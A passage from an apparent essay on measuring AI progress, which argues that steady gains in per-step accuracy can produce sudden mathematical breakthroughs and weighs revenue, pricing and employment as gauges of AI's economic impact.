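| 80% | 1 in 70,000 | 1.4% |
| 85% | 1 in 3,400 | 26% |
| 90% | 1 in 190 | 99% |
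| 95% | 1 in 13 | nearly 100% |

The model improves by five percentage points at each stage. With 1,000 attempts, two stages take it from almost certainly failing to prove the theorem to almost certainly proving it. The steps in a real proof aren't independent, and a mathematician or a model can often repair a bad one, so the actual numbers would differ. Making many attempts also helps only if someone can identify one that worked. Alpöge and Claude wrote their proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

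Open problems are also an unusual test because nobody has solved them yet. A model could improve from the level of a schoolchild to just below that of the best mathematicians without solving any of the famous ones. The Olympiad results from 2024 to 2026 recorded part of that improvement, while a list of solved open problems would have stayed nearly empty.

Once models pass that level, the number of results depends on how many problems are only slightly harder. Suppose one well-known problem becomes solvable over the first five index points, ten over the next five and 100 over the five after that. A steadily improving model would then produce proofs at a rapidly increasing rate. If most of the remaining problems were far harder, this surge would stop, even though the model was still improving at the same rate.

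The number of breakthroughs is therefore a poor measure of the pace of improvement, and so is the length of a proof. Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000, but the theorem is just as hard as before.

Sudden results are compatible with steady progress, as the threshold explanation shows, but they are just as compatible with a jump in ability. The rapid fall in OpenAI's training loss in 2026 is some evidence of a jump. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving a series of older and newer models the same hard problems and recording how often each model gets every intermediate step right. A steady rise in those rates would support the threshold explanation.

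### Economic value as a measure

Lewis considers economic indicators the least bad summary of AI progress. People already use money to compare very different kinds of work. The amount customers will pay for an upgraded model shows what the upgrade is worth to them, even if nobody can say how much capability it adds. A doubling of unemployment is also clearly worrying, but it is hard to know whether an index score of 300 should worry anyone.

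However, different economic indicators lead to different conclusions about how fast AI is changing the economy. Lewis notes that the revenue and investment of AI companies are growing roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment is hard to find.

This is partly because people take time to adopt new tools. Lewis suggests that models such as o3 may already have been good enough to transform programming, and that products and habits caught up only later. If so, a surge in use reflects better software around the model, or users having learned what it can do. Programmers may also have used the early gains to make their work more pleasant instead of producing more, a benefit that would not appear in the statistics.

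Some of the activity is harmful. Jones cites a survey of 1,150 American workers in which 40% said that, in the previous month, they had received low-quality AI-generated work that they or a colleague had to spend time fixing. The researchers estimated that this costs an organisation of 10,000 people $9 million a year, or $900 per worker.

Falling prices can make revenue misleading too. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra costs about 5% as much per task as Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam. If a customer moved $100 worth of such tasks from Fable to Astra, AI companies would earn about $5 for the same work. The customer would have to order about 20 times as many tasks to bring revenue back to $100.

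Customers also stop paying for improvements they don't need. Kan and colleagues argue that Fable 5.2 already costs more than it is worth for many tasks. They left fields such as government and real estate out of their benchmark because they expect frontier models to have the most impact elsewhere. The value of a large gain in capability may therefore range from nothing to a great deal, depending on the customer.

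Small gains can be worth a lot when customers want only the best. Lewis compares this to football, where the greatest players earn many times as much as ordinary professionals without running many times faster. If all law firms bought whichever model was slightly better at legal work, an improvement that barely changed a model's index score could multiply its maker's revenue.
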